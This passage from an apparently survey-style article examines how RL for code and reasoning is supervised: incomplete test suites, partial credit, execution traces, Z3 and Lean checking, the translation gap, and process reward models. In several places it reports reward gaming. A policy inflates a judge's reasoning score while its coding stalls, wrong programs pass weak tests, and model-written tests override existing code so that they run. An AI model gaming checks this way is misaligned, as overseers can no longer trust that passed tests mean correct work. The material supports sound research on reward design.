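The models are old, but their scores show something about test suites that still matters. Each model wrote one program per task, so the percentages convert into counts. If the enlarged suite's verdict counts as the truth, the original tests had these false positive rates:

| Model | Passed original tests | Passed enlarged suite | Wrong programs that the original tests accepted |
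|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B | 40 | 34 | 6 of 130 (5%) |
| ChatGPT | 120 | 104 | 16 of 60 (27%) |
| GPT-4 | 145 | 125 | 20 of 39 (51%) |

Every row uses the same tests, but their false positive rate is ten times higher for the strongest model than for the weakest. A weak model's wrong programs probably fail on almost any input, whereas a strong model's tend to fail only on unusual ones. A test suite's false positive rate therefore depends on the policy, as its precision does. That rate, and with it Youden's J, can get worse as the policy gets better.

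The choice of tests matters more than the number. Liu and colleagues also cut the enlarged suite down in several ways and scored GPT-4 again, and found that a few tests aimed at mistakes models really make caught most of the wrong programs that several hundred tests caught. When they kept tests that other models' wrong programs had failed, about 14 per task, GPT-4 scored 78.7%, close to its 76.2% on the full suite. When they instead kept just enough tests to execute every branch of the reference solution, about 11 per task, it still scored 86.0%.

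Gupta and Joshi report that audits of repository-level tasks, in which a model patches an existing codebase, also find wrong patches that pass the tests.

### Training on incomplete tests

A test suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time the policy writes it. These systematic errors don't average out over training, unlike the random flips that Plesner and colleagues added to test verdicts in a study of noisy rewards. Chuyifei Zhang (not the Zhang who filtered GSM8K solutions with an arithmetic script) measured how systematic errors affect a policy in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026). Zhang *preregistered* the study, fixing the main analyses before collecting the data.

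The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. MBPP+, an extension built with EvalPlus, adds about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 250 tasks for 400 steps. In one version, a program earned the reward by passing the original tests, and in the other by passing the extra tests. Everything else was the same, and Zhang ran each version five times. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both sets of trained models on 292 tasks not used in training.

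The models trained on the original tests collected 8.37 points more reward during training. On the held-out tasks they were 0.20 points behind, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. This interval rules out a loss of 1.5 points, the margin Zhang set in advance. Both versions beat the untrained model by more than two points on held-out MBPP tasks. So the incomplete original tests made the training score misleading but did not measurably harm the policy.

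Zhang's explanation is that training selected errors the model already made rather than teaching it new ones. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed at about 15% throughout training. Untrained models already produced the same characteristic wrong outputs on most of the tasks where these errors kept recurring. GRPO gives a wrong program that passes the same advantage as a correct one, so within a group the update doesn't favor one over the other. But in about 12% of the groups with any passing program, every passing program was wrong, so the whole positive update went to wrong code. The share of such groups didn't grow, either in these runs or in 800-step runs with two other small models, although one of those models had too few runs to rule out a moderate rise.

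This is careful work, and the absence of harm is convincing for models of this size on short tasks. It is much weaker evidence about large models on long tasks, where the policy has more room to find gaps in the tests. The Qwen model trained on original tests was 1.6 points behind on held-out tasks whose original tests were weak, which hints at local damage, but a second model showed a difference of similar size in the opposite direction.

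Weak test suites are easy to find before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and computed the share of programs passing the task's suite that failed the extra tests. This share predicted which tasks would later reward false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 tasks flagged by this audit, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

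The false positives were also concentrated in a few suites. By Zhang's count, repairing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of the false positives. That figure comes from tallying false positives by suite, without retraining on repaired suites. Repairing those 18 would make the training score more trustworthy, but it probably wouldn't make the policy noticeably better at this scale, since replacing all 250 suites changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20 points.

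A strong model can find many of these false positives by reading the code. Zhang measured this by the chance that a judge scores a correct passing program above a wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached about 0.89 on the small models' programs, but only 0.62 on its own. Another strong model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, was similarly weak at judging its own programs, and swapping the two judges made no clear difference. This part of the study was exploratory and covered only two judges. Together with the EvalPlus figures, though, the results suggest that wrong programs from stronger models are harder to catch, whether the supervisor runs them or reads them.

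### When the tests are wrong

A test can also reject a correct program. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs from the main experiment that failed the extra tests, and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. Many of the others failed for reasons such as a faulty expected output, an input that the task doesn't allow, or a time limit. Under the first audit rules, the share of wrong programs was 68.84%, and it fell as Zhang found more faults in the tests.

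One of the faulty suites checks programs that find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference solution overwrites its record each time a run ends rather than keeping the maximum. For "Aaa", it returns 0 instead of 1. The expected outputs came from this solution, so 48 of the 102 extra tests require a wrong answer, and every correct program fails the suite.

Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One date-validation function rejected 31 December 1999 because it lacked a pair of brackets, and none of the original tests exposed the bug. An automatically generated test takes its expected answer from the reference program, so adding tests without checking that program can replace false positives (wrong code that passes) with false negatives (correct code that fails).

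Tests get worse when a model also writes the expected outputs. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which a model wrote new tests to repair weak suites. The new tests were defective 61.9% of the time, rejecting a reference patch known to be correct. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found that only about 40–50% of model-written tests were usable. In several cases, when a test failed to compile or run, the model added a new class meant to override part of the existing code instead of correcting the test. Such a test may no longer check the real program.

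Model-written tests can be too lenient as well. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, notes that a test's expected result can agree with a faulty program. This could easily happen when the model works out the expected result by reading that program. A model that works from the task description alone avoids this problem but has to predict the output itself, and a wrong prediction makes the test reject correct code. Running each new test on a trusted solution catches the wrong predictions, but many tasks have no trusted solution, and the HumanEval defects show that even published solutions need checking.

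### Signals finer than pass or fail

On hard tasks, often every program in a GRPO group fails at least one test, so a pass/fail reward gives no signal. The simplest finer signal is *partial credit*, where the reward is the share of tests passed. Like the pass/fail reward, partial credit supervises only the program, but it distinguishes between programs that fail different numbers of tests.

Partial credit can still train a worse policy. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a pass-or-fail reward on competition problems from Codeforces. Partial credit left far fewer groups without a signal, but the final policy solved fewer problems. The researchers attribute this to easy tests. Before training, the model passed more than 90% of the tests over 80% of the time on 53% of the problems in TACO, a training set.

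Suppose a task has nine easy tests and one hard one. Three programs pass all the easy tests and fail the hard one, so each scores 0.9. A fourth program passes the hard test but fails three easy ones, so it scores 0.7. The group's mean is 0.85, so the update makes the only program that passed the hard test less likely.

Wang and colleagues' method, VeRPO, gives test $j$ the weight

$$w_j=\frac{e^{-\alpha\rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j)+\delta}$$

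Here $\rho_j$ is the share of sampled programs that pass the test, $\hat N(\rho_j)$ estimates how many tests in the suite have a similar pass rate, and $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are constants. The denominator makes a group of similar tests count roughly as one test, and the numerator gives harder tests more weight. If the nine easy tests together count as one, the first three programs score 1.0 and the fourth scores about 1.67, so the update now favours the fourth. VeRPO adds a separate reward for passing the whole suite, because partial credit alone rewards programs that the tests have shown to be wrong. Wang and colleagues report gains of up to 8.83 points over other methods.

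**Execution traces.** An interpreter can record which statement runs at each step and what every variable holds at that point. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, turn this record into questions with definite answers. The policy gets a program and an input, and has to predict the output as well as details such as the next statement to run or the type and value of a variable. The reward is

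$$R=2\left[(1-\alpha)R_{\text{output}}+\alpha R_{\text{trace}}\right]$$

where $R_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the predicted output is right and $R_{\text{trace}}$ is the share of trace questions answered correctly. With $\alpha=0.5$, a correct output and six right answers out of ten earn 1.6 of a possible 2.

Execution traces can supervise reasoning about what an existing program does, but not the thinking that leads to a new program. After a warm-up on worked examples, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on outputs alone averaged 76.3 on tests of execution reasoning, and one trained on traces as well averaged 80.8. The biggest gain, from 51.4 to 73.0, was on predicting a program's path, which is close to what the trace questions train. On one test of inferring a program's input from its output, the score fell from 84.3 to 81.0.

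The better evidence is that the skill carried over to writing code. After Tang and colleagues trained both models further on unit tests, the one that had learned from traces averaged 57.1 on code generation, compared with 54.9 for the other. A model trained on unit tests alone averaged 53.9.

Execution can also supervise reasoning in ordinary language if the problem is generated from a program. *The Imitation Game* (2026) generates problems this way and runs the program to get the reference answer. A second version of its reward gives graded credit for partly correct reasoning. The step judges it uses for comparison were trained only on mathematics, which limits their use on other kinds of problems.

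**Type checkers and static analysers** inspect a program without running it. A type checker can flag an attempt to add a number to text, and a *linter* flags suspicious patterns such as an unused variable. These tools supervise only the program and can't determine whether it solves the task. The `common` function above would pass a type checker because it returns a list.

Static checks work surprisingly well as rewards. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian et al., 2026) compared five rewards on four models. Static checking alone improved three of the four, and it cut training time by up to half for some of them. Perhaps much of what these models had to learn was to stop writing code that can't run, in which case a model that already avoids such code would have less to gain.

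Static tools also report where a fault is, which a failed test usually doesn't. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) uses fault locations to train models to write web pages. It converts messages from a compiler, a linter and a model judge into penalties on specific lines, and spreads each penalty over neighbouring lines with decreasing weight. This is process supervision of the program's text rather than of the reasoning before it.

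**Process reward models trained on execution feedback.** Tests usually can't check a half-written program because it won't run. Some researchers therefore use execution to label training data for a process reward model (PRM), which can then score unfinished work. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes PRL-Coder, which alters and rewrites lines of code and uses the compiler to verify the results. The PRM trained on these labels scores the program line by line.

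Other judges cover both the program and the reasoning. *RM -RF* (2026) mentions one that learns from pairs of thoughts and code, labelled by whether the code passed, and then scores each reasoning step. A passing label shows that the reasoning led to a working result on the tests, which doesn't establish that the reasoning was sound. The survey recommends using such scores only to fill in sparse feedback and still letting the final tests decide what counts as success.

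### Rewarding the reasoning behind a correct program

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, follow a strict version of that advice. Their method, which first circulated as Posterior-GRPO, supervises both the reasoning and the program, but it rewards good reasoning only if the program passes every test. To train the reasoning judge, they had a model write out its reasoning for a problem, then an improved version and a version with a deliberate flaw such as a factual error or a missing step. The judge learned to prefer the better of two versions. The policy's reward is

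$$R=R_{\text{format}}+R_{\text{tests}}+\mathbf{1}\{R_{\text{tests}}=1\}\cdot R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

where $R_{\text{reasoning}}$ is the judge's score, between 0 and 1. Leaving out the format term, a passing program with a reasoning score of 0.2 earns 1.2, and a failing program with a score of 0.9 earns nothing. If the three terms were simply added, the failing program would get 0.9. In a group where every program failed, the policy could then raise its reward only by writing reasoning that the judge liked better.

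When Fan and colleagues tried the simple sum, the policy exploited it. The reasoning score rose to nearly 1 within 50 steps while performance on coding problems stagnated. Scaling the reasoning score by the share of tests passed also did worse than the strict condition. Under the strict condition, the reasoning score rose slowly and coding performance rose with it.

Across several benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4% before training, 54.9% after GRPO with test results as the reward, and 58.5% when the reasoning reward was added. Part of the second gain may come from groups where every program passes, because the reasoning scores still differ within those groups.

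On 219 pairs of good and flawed reasoning that the researchers had checked by hand, the judge picked the better one 62.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A judge this weak was still useful, presumably because the tests removed most of the wrong programs before its score counted.

The reasoning reward also worked alongside a compiler-based one, which distinguishes between programs that fail to compile, crash, fail a test or pass. After 400 training steps, the model scored 24.1% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, with the compiler-based reward, 25.3% with the reasoning reward and 27.1% with both. On the hardest problems, however, the combination did worse than the reasoning reward alone.

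The strict condition makes the reasoning reward depend on the quality of the tests. When Fan and colleagues compared reasoning with test results, they found sound reasoning whose program failed because of a missing import, and flawed reasoning whose program passed. Under the strict condition, the sound reasoning earns no credit, while the response with flawed reasoning earns the full test reward plus whatever score the judge gives its reasoning.

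## What can logic solvers and proof checkers supervise?

A logic solver can supervise a single reasoning step by determining whether the conclusion follows from the premises the policy cites. Unlike a test suite, it can cover every case at once, because it works on the form of an argument rather than on examples. The premises and the conclusion must be in a formal language, though, and putting them into that form is most of the difficulty.

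### How to check one step

Z3, made by Microsoft Research, is an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver. It takes a set of formulas, which may involve arithmetic as well as true-or-false statements, and looks for values that make them all true. If such values exist, the formulas are *satisfiable*. To check a reasoning step, a developer gives Z3 the step's premises and the *negation* of its conclusion. If these can't all be true together, the conclusion is true whenever the premises are, so the step is valid. If they can, the values Z3 finds are a counterexample.

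Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, give a small example. The facts are that A implies B, that B implies C, and that A is true. A model has to show that C is true, and it writes two steps. ("A implies B" is the same as "not A, or B", written $\neg A\lor B$.)

| Step | Premises cited | Conclusion | Formulas for Z3 | Can they all hold? | Verdict |
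|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A implies B; A | B | $\neg A\lor B,\; A,\; \neg B$ | no | valid |
| 2 | A implies B; B | C | $\neg A\lor B,\; B,\; \neg C$ | yes, if A and B are true and C is false | invalid |

Step 2 fails because the model cited "A implies B" where it needed "B implies C", even though C follows from the three facts. An answer checker would miss this error, and so would Z3 if it only tested whether the three original facts entail C.

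Checking steps one at a time can miss circular reasoning. Suppose the facts are B, "B implies C" and "C implies A", and the model has to prove A. It derives C, writes "assume A", and then concludes A. Each step is valid on its own, but the model has assumed what it was supposed to prove. Kamoi and colleagues point out that checking the whole solution catches this error, because the check tracks whether each assumption has been properly discharged.

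With proof assistants such as Isabelle and Lean, a person or a model supplies the proof, and the software checks that every inference obeys the rules of the logic. In Lean, a small core program called the *kernel* does the final checking. Proof assistants handle much richer mathematics than Z3, but a rejection is less informative, because a step may be true even if the supplied proof of it fails.

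Isabelle normally stops at the first error. To check every step, Kamoi and colleagues used the keyword `sorry`, which makes Isabelle accept a claim without proof. They ran Isabelle once for each step, with `sorry` replacing the proofs of all the other steps.

### Training step judges on formal labels

Kamoi and colleagues' method, FoVer, uses these verdicts as training data for process reward models (PRMs). Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B wrote solutions in formal notation. Z3 then labelled 20,000 steps from logic puzzles, and Isabelle labelled 20,000 from proofs about school-level word problems. Half of the 40,000 steps are errors. Labelling needed no human annotators or graphics processors. Z3 checked all the logic data in under ten minutes, and Isabelle took about three seconds per step.

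The labels can be right even when the formal problem mistranslates the word problem. In one published example, Qwen turned a question about two people's ages into premises containing 2010 − 2022 + 2005, and a later step replaced that expression with 83. Isabelle correctly marked the step wrong, since the error doesn't depend on the original question. FoVer fine-tunes the same two models on the formal labels and then has them judge steps written in English, without ever translating those steps into logic.

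This worked surprisingly well for finding errors. Kamoi and colleagues tested the judges on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. They measured AUROC, the percent chance that a judge scores a correct step above a wrong one. They also tested selection, where a judge picks one of seven solutions to each problem.

| Judge | Step AUROC | Best-of-7, logic | Best-of-7, mathematics |
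|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 67.4 | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FoVer | 77.3 | 50.6% | 54.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 75.9 | 54.2% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, FoVer | 85.8 | 56.6% | 66.2% |

AUROC rose by about ten points for both models, including on olympiad problems much harder than anything in the training data. In an earlier version of the experiment, training on logic puzzles alone also made both models better at finding mathematical errors. That suggests the judges learned something general about whether a conclusion follows. The best training mix is still unclear, because for Llama, combining the two kinds of data gave worse error detection than using either one alone.

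### Why selection improved so little

A ten-point increase in AUROC raised best-of-7 accuracy by between 1.4 and 2.4 points. But on the MATH problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 54.4% to 53.6%.

The main reason is probably that the judge's choice matters only when the seven solutions include both right and wrong ones. If that is true of 20 problems out of 100, a judge that improves from picking correctly on 60% of those to 70% adds only two percentage points to overall accuracy.

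The earlier version of the experiment, which used five candidates, fits this explanation. Choosing at random among Qwen's solutions averaged 59.9% over four mathematics benchmarks. The untrained judge averaged 61.6% (step AUROC 75.6), the FoVer judge 63.7% (87.6), and a PRM built for mathematics 65.5% (95.3). Even the mathematics PRM, with its near-perfect AUROC, gained only about four points over the untrained judge. The FoVer judge looks better when measured against random choice, since its gain was more than double the untrained judge's.

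The two measures also depend on different abilities. AUROC pools steps from many problems, so a judge can do better on it by giving low scores to steps in hard problems, where mistakes are common, but this doesn't help it choose between two solutions to the same problem. Selection also depended on each solution's *lowest* step score, so a single falsely low score could count against a correct solution. If 5% of correct steps get a falsely low score, a correct ten-step solution has a 40% chance of containing one or more. And best-of-7 counts right answers, so spotting a bad step in a solution that ends correctly doesn't improve a judge's result. Kamoi and colleagues didn't measure how much each effect contributed.

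### Having the policy write checkable steps

FoVer uses solvers only to label data. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses a solver to compute the reward. The policy writes each step twice, as an explanation in English and as a structured record. The record contains an identifier, the logical rule, the conclusion in formal notation, and the premises or earlier steps it depends on (fewer than five). A prover then checks every record.

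A response gets a reward of 1 if its answer is right and every step passes, 0.3 if the answer is right but some step fails, 0.1 if only the format is right, and 0 otherwise. Responses with valid steps therefore score higher even in a GRPO group where every answer is right.

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 769 logic puzzles. These are the results on the hard test puzzles:

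| Training reward | Right answer | Right answer with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 46.0% | 9.0% |
| Answer only | 91.3% | 22.0% |
| Complete Lean proof | 92.3% | 33.1% |
| Structured steps | 93.0% | 76.1% |

The answer-only row counts against the argument by Wen and colleagues that rewarding right answers also improves the reasoning. Their argument depends on flawed reasoning reaching the right answer much less often than correct reasoning does, but the answer to each of these puzzles is "true" or "false", so even a guess is right about half the time.

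Asking for complete Lean proofs helped much less, because few of the model's scripts compiled, and those that did tended to call a single automatic proof command that had little to do with the written reasoning. On a harder set of puzzles, the Lean version's reasoning was sound 10.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the answer-only version and 56.1% for the version with structured steps.

The soundness figures come from another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, and the audit by Taşaltı and colleagues is a reason not to trust such judges too far. But the difference between 22% and 76% is probably too large to be an artefact of the judge. A more basic limitation is that the prover checks only the records, so the policy could put a flawed explanation next to a valid record and still receive the full reward. The puzzles' premises were also already in formal notation, so the policy never had to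 translate the problem.

### Translating steps after the fact

The alternative is to leave the policy unchanged and translate its finished solution. Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*, first tried this with Coq, another proof assistant. Fewer than 10% of the correct solutions passed, because a Coq proof has to spell out every detail and ordinary solutions leave most of them out.

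Their own system, MATH-VF, is less strict because it allows gaps between premises and conclusions. DeepSeek-V3 rewrites the solution in a simpler notation, lists the premises of each conclusion, and then judges each conclusion with help from Z3 and SymPy. The model fills the gaps with its own judgment, so its verdict is not a proof.

MATH-VF had an F1 score of 74.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 78.3 for a 72-billion-parameter PRM trained for mathematics. F1 here balances catching errors against passing sound solutions. MATH-VF needed no training, and its score varied less with problem difficulty. When it chose among eight solutions, its accuracy ranged from 0.7 points below a majority vote to 5 points above, with the largest gain for the weakest policy.

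The worked example that Zhou and Zhang print contains a mistake that illustrates the main danger of this approach. With its terms grouped, the function is

$$f(x)=3^x\,(x^2-y-1)+(x^2-y-1)$$

and the step to verify is that if $f(x)<0$, then $x^2<y$. The printed output of the algebra tool factors $f$ as $(3^x+1)(x^2-y+1)$. The first factor is always positive, so the model asks Z3 whether $x^2-y+1<0$ and $x^2\ge y$ can both hold. Z3 correctly answers that they can't, and the model accepts the step.

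But the second factor should be $x^2-y-1$. If $x$ and $y$ are both 0, then $f(x)=-2$, while $x^2$ is not less than $y$, so the step is false. The wrong sign may be a misprint, or it may come from the language model that operates the algebra tool. In either case, Z3 gave a correct verdict on a formula that didn't match $f$.

### Training a model to use the solver

In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to do the translation and revise it. The model writes a program in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, and sends it to Z3. It reads the verdict or error message, tries again if necessary, and then answers.

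A conclusion counts as proved only if the premises and the negated conclusion cannot all be true together, as in Kamoi and colleagues' example, and the premises can all be true on their own. Without the second condition, Z3 would confirm any conclusion from a translation that contained both "A" and "not A".

Ganguly and colleagues sampled attempts from a teacher model and kept those that reached the right answer and included a working, non-trivial Z3 program representing the problem. They fine-tuned a model on these attempts, then trained it to prefer them over weaker ones, including attempts that got the right answer with poor formal support. Across 37 benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 85.6% to 97.0%, and the share of problems it got right on all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%. A 27-billion-parameter model, already at 99.1% accuracy, rose to 99.5%.

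On five harder benchmarks, a model fine-tuned on final answers alone solved 12.6% of problems on all four attempts, compared with 40.9% for one fine-tuned on whole sessions with the solver. Dropping the requirement that programs be non-trivial and represent the problem lowered the second figure only to 40.3%. The improvement therefore came largely from practice with the solver, and filtering for good translations made little difference, at least to accuracy.

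High accuracy also doesn't show that the programs represent the problems correctly. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that no automatic check can certify this. Even if a trusted translation existed for comparison, no general procedure can decide whether two formulas of first-order logic are equivalent.

### The translation gap

A proof checker can't check whether a formal statement captures what someone meant. So even when the checker itself makes practically no errors, the whole supervisor, which includes the translation into formal language, can still often be wrong.

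In step-level supervision, the translator also has to preserve mistakes. For this reason, *FaithformBench* (2026) extends the definition of a faithful translation to invalid steps. For example, when translating the faulty second step in the first table, a translator might cite "B implies C" because the step needs it, which would remove the policy's error before Z3 ran. A bad translation can also lead to the right verdict by luck. *LeanSide* (2026), which tests a system that checks students' proofs in Lean, had experts judge the accuracy of each verdict separately from the faithfulness of the translation.

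The best evidence on how often translation fails comes from benchmarks, where the translations are supposed to be good. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used collections of Lean problems. Its automatic checkers raised 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of these collections. Many warnings are harmless and some versions overlap, so this count is not an error rate, but 398 of the findings come with a machine-checked certificate of a defect.

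One defective problem defines two sets of numbers, $M=\{a^2+1\}$ and $N=\{b^2-4b+5\}$, for positive whole numbers $a$ and $b$. The correct answer is that $M$ lies inside $N$, because $M$ is 2, 5, 10 and so on, and $N$ contains those numbers and also the number 1. The Lean version uses natural numbers, for which subtraction stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. $b^2-4b$ therefore equals 0 for $b=1$, 2 and 3, and $N$ becomes 5, 10, 17 and so on. $N$ then lies inside $M$, and the statement to be proved is false.

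Another problem concerns an infinite word whose shortest repeating period is $N$. The Lean version assumed that no smaller number is a period, but did not exclude 0. Every word trivially repeats after 0 letters, so the assumption is contradictory and any conclusion follows from it.

The first kind of defect makes a supervisor reject correct reasoning, and the second makes it accept a proof that establishes nothing. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested the first kind on 20 defective problems. Two provers solved none of the problems as published. After the problems were repaired, one prover solved three and the other solved two. As for the second kind, provers scored lower on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, after its overly weak statements were corrected.

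Automatic checks seem to find only a small share of defects. They certified five among the 371 problems in the original ProofNet. *Ground False*, an audit of 367 ProofNet statements, classified 104 as false and another 100 as unfaithful in some other way, 56% in total. Faithfulness is partly a matter of opinion, but differences of opinion are unlikely to account for the 104 false statements. Language models can help with screening, but not with the final decision. On a set of 92 problems with known faults, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its alarms were correct.

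These errors add up when a system translates a problem and then proves it. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* tested this on olympiad-style problems and gave credit only if the proof matched the original question. The best accuracy was about 36%. The published figures for the two stages were 97% and 69%, which multiply to 67%, so the separate figures must overstate what the stages achieve together. Gupta and Joshi cite a pipeline that translates answers into formal statements before proving them and has a precision of 84.5%, so about one in six of the answers it accepts is wrong even though each has a proof.

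The checking software can also have bugs. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug in one proof command could make Lean report success even though the kernel had checked nothing. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that it affected at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. *ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, proposes auditing provers for problems like this and for bad statements, for example by inspecting which axioms a proof uses and searching for counterexamples to the statement.

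### When people check the statement

The translation gap is much easier to manage when there is one important statement and experts read it. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a Lean version of the proof followed a day later. OpenAI announced this in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The same month, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026). The kernel checks the inferences in proofs like these, so people can concentrate on whether the definitions and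 the theorem have the intended meaning.

That reading is still necessary when AI systems write the formal proofs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a pipeline in which ChatGPT explained proofs and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, translated them into formal ones. The pipeline formalised solutions to about ten problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős with little human help. But Aristotle proved a weaker version of one problem than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed the faulty translation until the proof turned out to be trivial. The formal version of another problem applied the condition that a number isn't zero to the wrong variable.

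Formal proofs about software depend on the same kind of reading. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that the engineers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, had to revise their formal specification many times to match what the system was meant to do. A proof covers only the properties in the specification, so a program proved free of memory errors could still compute the wrong result.

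Supervising a policy's reasoning this way is harder, because every step is a new statement that needs its own translation. A training run with millions of responses produces too many translations for experts to read, so a model has to judge them or judge the steps directly.

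## Can a trained model judge reasoning steps?

A process reward model (PRM) reads the policy's steps as ordinary text, so nobody has to translate them into code or logic first. However, its judgments are not guaranteed to be correct. Their quality depends on the underlying language model and the training labels, and good step labels are hard to get.

### From step labels to one score

Developers usually make a PRM by fine-tuning a language model on solutions in which every step has a label $y_t$, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. At the end of each step, the model outputs a score $r_t$ between 0 and 1. Training minimises

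$$L=-\sum_t\left[y_t\log r_t+(1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\right]$$

A wrong step adds 2.30 to this loss if the PRM scores it at 0.9, and 0.11 if the PRM scores it at 0.1. After training, the PRM can score every step of a finished solution in one pass.

Best-of-N needs one number per solution, so a developer has to combine the step scores. The usual rules take the lowest score, the product of all the scores, or the score of the last step. They can disagree, as with these three made-up solutions:

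| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 for each of five steps | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Q | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| R | 0.90, 0.30, 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.98 |

P ranks first by minimum score, Q by the product of the scores, and R by the score of the last step. The product is the probability that every step is correct if the scores are accurate and the errors are independent. It penalizes long solutions such as P. The last-step rule ignores the doubtful step in R, which makes sense only if the final score already reflects earlier mistakes.

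### Labels from people

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiments behind OpenAI's announcement on process supervision. Human labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral, nearly always stopping at the first mistake. Most of these solutions had wrong final answers but were rated highly by the latest process reward model (PRM) at the time. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of them, so human labels were likely to be useful for training it.

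Choosing among 1,860 candidate solutions per problem, the process reward model (PRM) picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. Scoring each solution by the minimum of its step scores instead of their product, or counting neutral steps as wrong, changed this by less than a percentage point. An outcome reward model (ORM) did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the PRM's lead grew with the number of candidates. But the two reward models were trained on different solutions, and the ORM's training set was about ten times larger, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels.

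For a cleaner test, Lightman and colleagues used the large PRM instead of human labellers. They sampled up to 200 solutions per problem from a small generator, then trained small reward models on the same solutions, each with one of three kinds of label: the large PRM's judgement of each step up to the first mistake, its judgement of the whole solution, or whether the final answer matched the reference.

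Lightman and colleagues then used each small model to choose among 500 candidate solutions. Models trained on step labels chose correct solutions most often at every training set size. Models trained on the large PRM's whole-solution judgments also did better than those trained on final-answer labels, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to the PRM's better handling of right answers with bad reasoning. Step labels therefore seem to help both by showing where a solution went wrong and by not marking badly reasoned solutions as correct.

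Because the final test counted right answers, the result isn't just a measure of agreement with the large PRM. The same set-up suggested that labelling convincing wrong solutions makes each label about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. In that set-up, a small amount of process supervision also performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, which may explain why Uesato and colleagues found that the two methods tied on final answers.

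The large PRM still made mistakes that a careful reader would catch. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have five balls of different colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The PRM accepted a step in which the policy counted 5 ways out of 30 for the bags to end up the same. There are actually 10, because Bob has two balls of the matching colour to choose from.

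### Labels from sampled continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, avoided human labels by defining a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. A second model, the *completer*, continues the solution $N$ times from step $t$. If $a_j$ is the answer of continuation $j$ and $a^*$ is the reference answer, the step gets a soft or a hard label:

$$y_t^{\text{soft}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{a_j=a^*\}\qquad y_t^{\text{hard}}=\mathbf{1}\{\text{some } a_j=a^*\}$$

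Take Maya again, who buys 4 boxes of 12 pens, gives away 9 and has 39 left. Suppose the completer continues eight times from a correct first step and eight times from a wrong one:

| First step | Continuations that reach 39 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 4 = 48 | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 12 × 4 = 46 | 5 | 0.625 | 1 |

In five of the continuations from 46, the completer redoes the multiplication and reaches the right answer. The wrong step therefore gets a hard label of "correct", and even its soft label is above one half. The labels measure whether the completer can reach the right answer from a step, which a capable completer can do from many wrong steps.

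The opposite error occurs on hard problems. If each continuation succeeds with probability $q$, the hard label is 1 with probability $1-(1-q)^N$. For $q=0.1$ and eight continuations, that is 57%. A correct step in a problem the completer rarely solves and a wrong step it rarely repairs can both have this probability, so the label can't distinguish them.

These labels were still useful. When the PRM from *Math-Shepherd* chose among 256 candidate solutions per problem from a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, accuracy on MATH-500 was 47.0%, against 45.3% with an ORM. *Math-Shepherd* also used the PRM in PPO training to give a reward at the end of each reasoning step, which raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K. Training with the ORM reached 81.8%.

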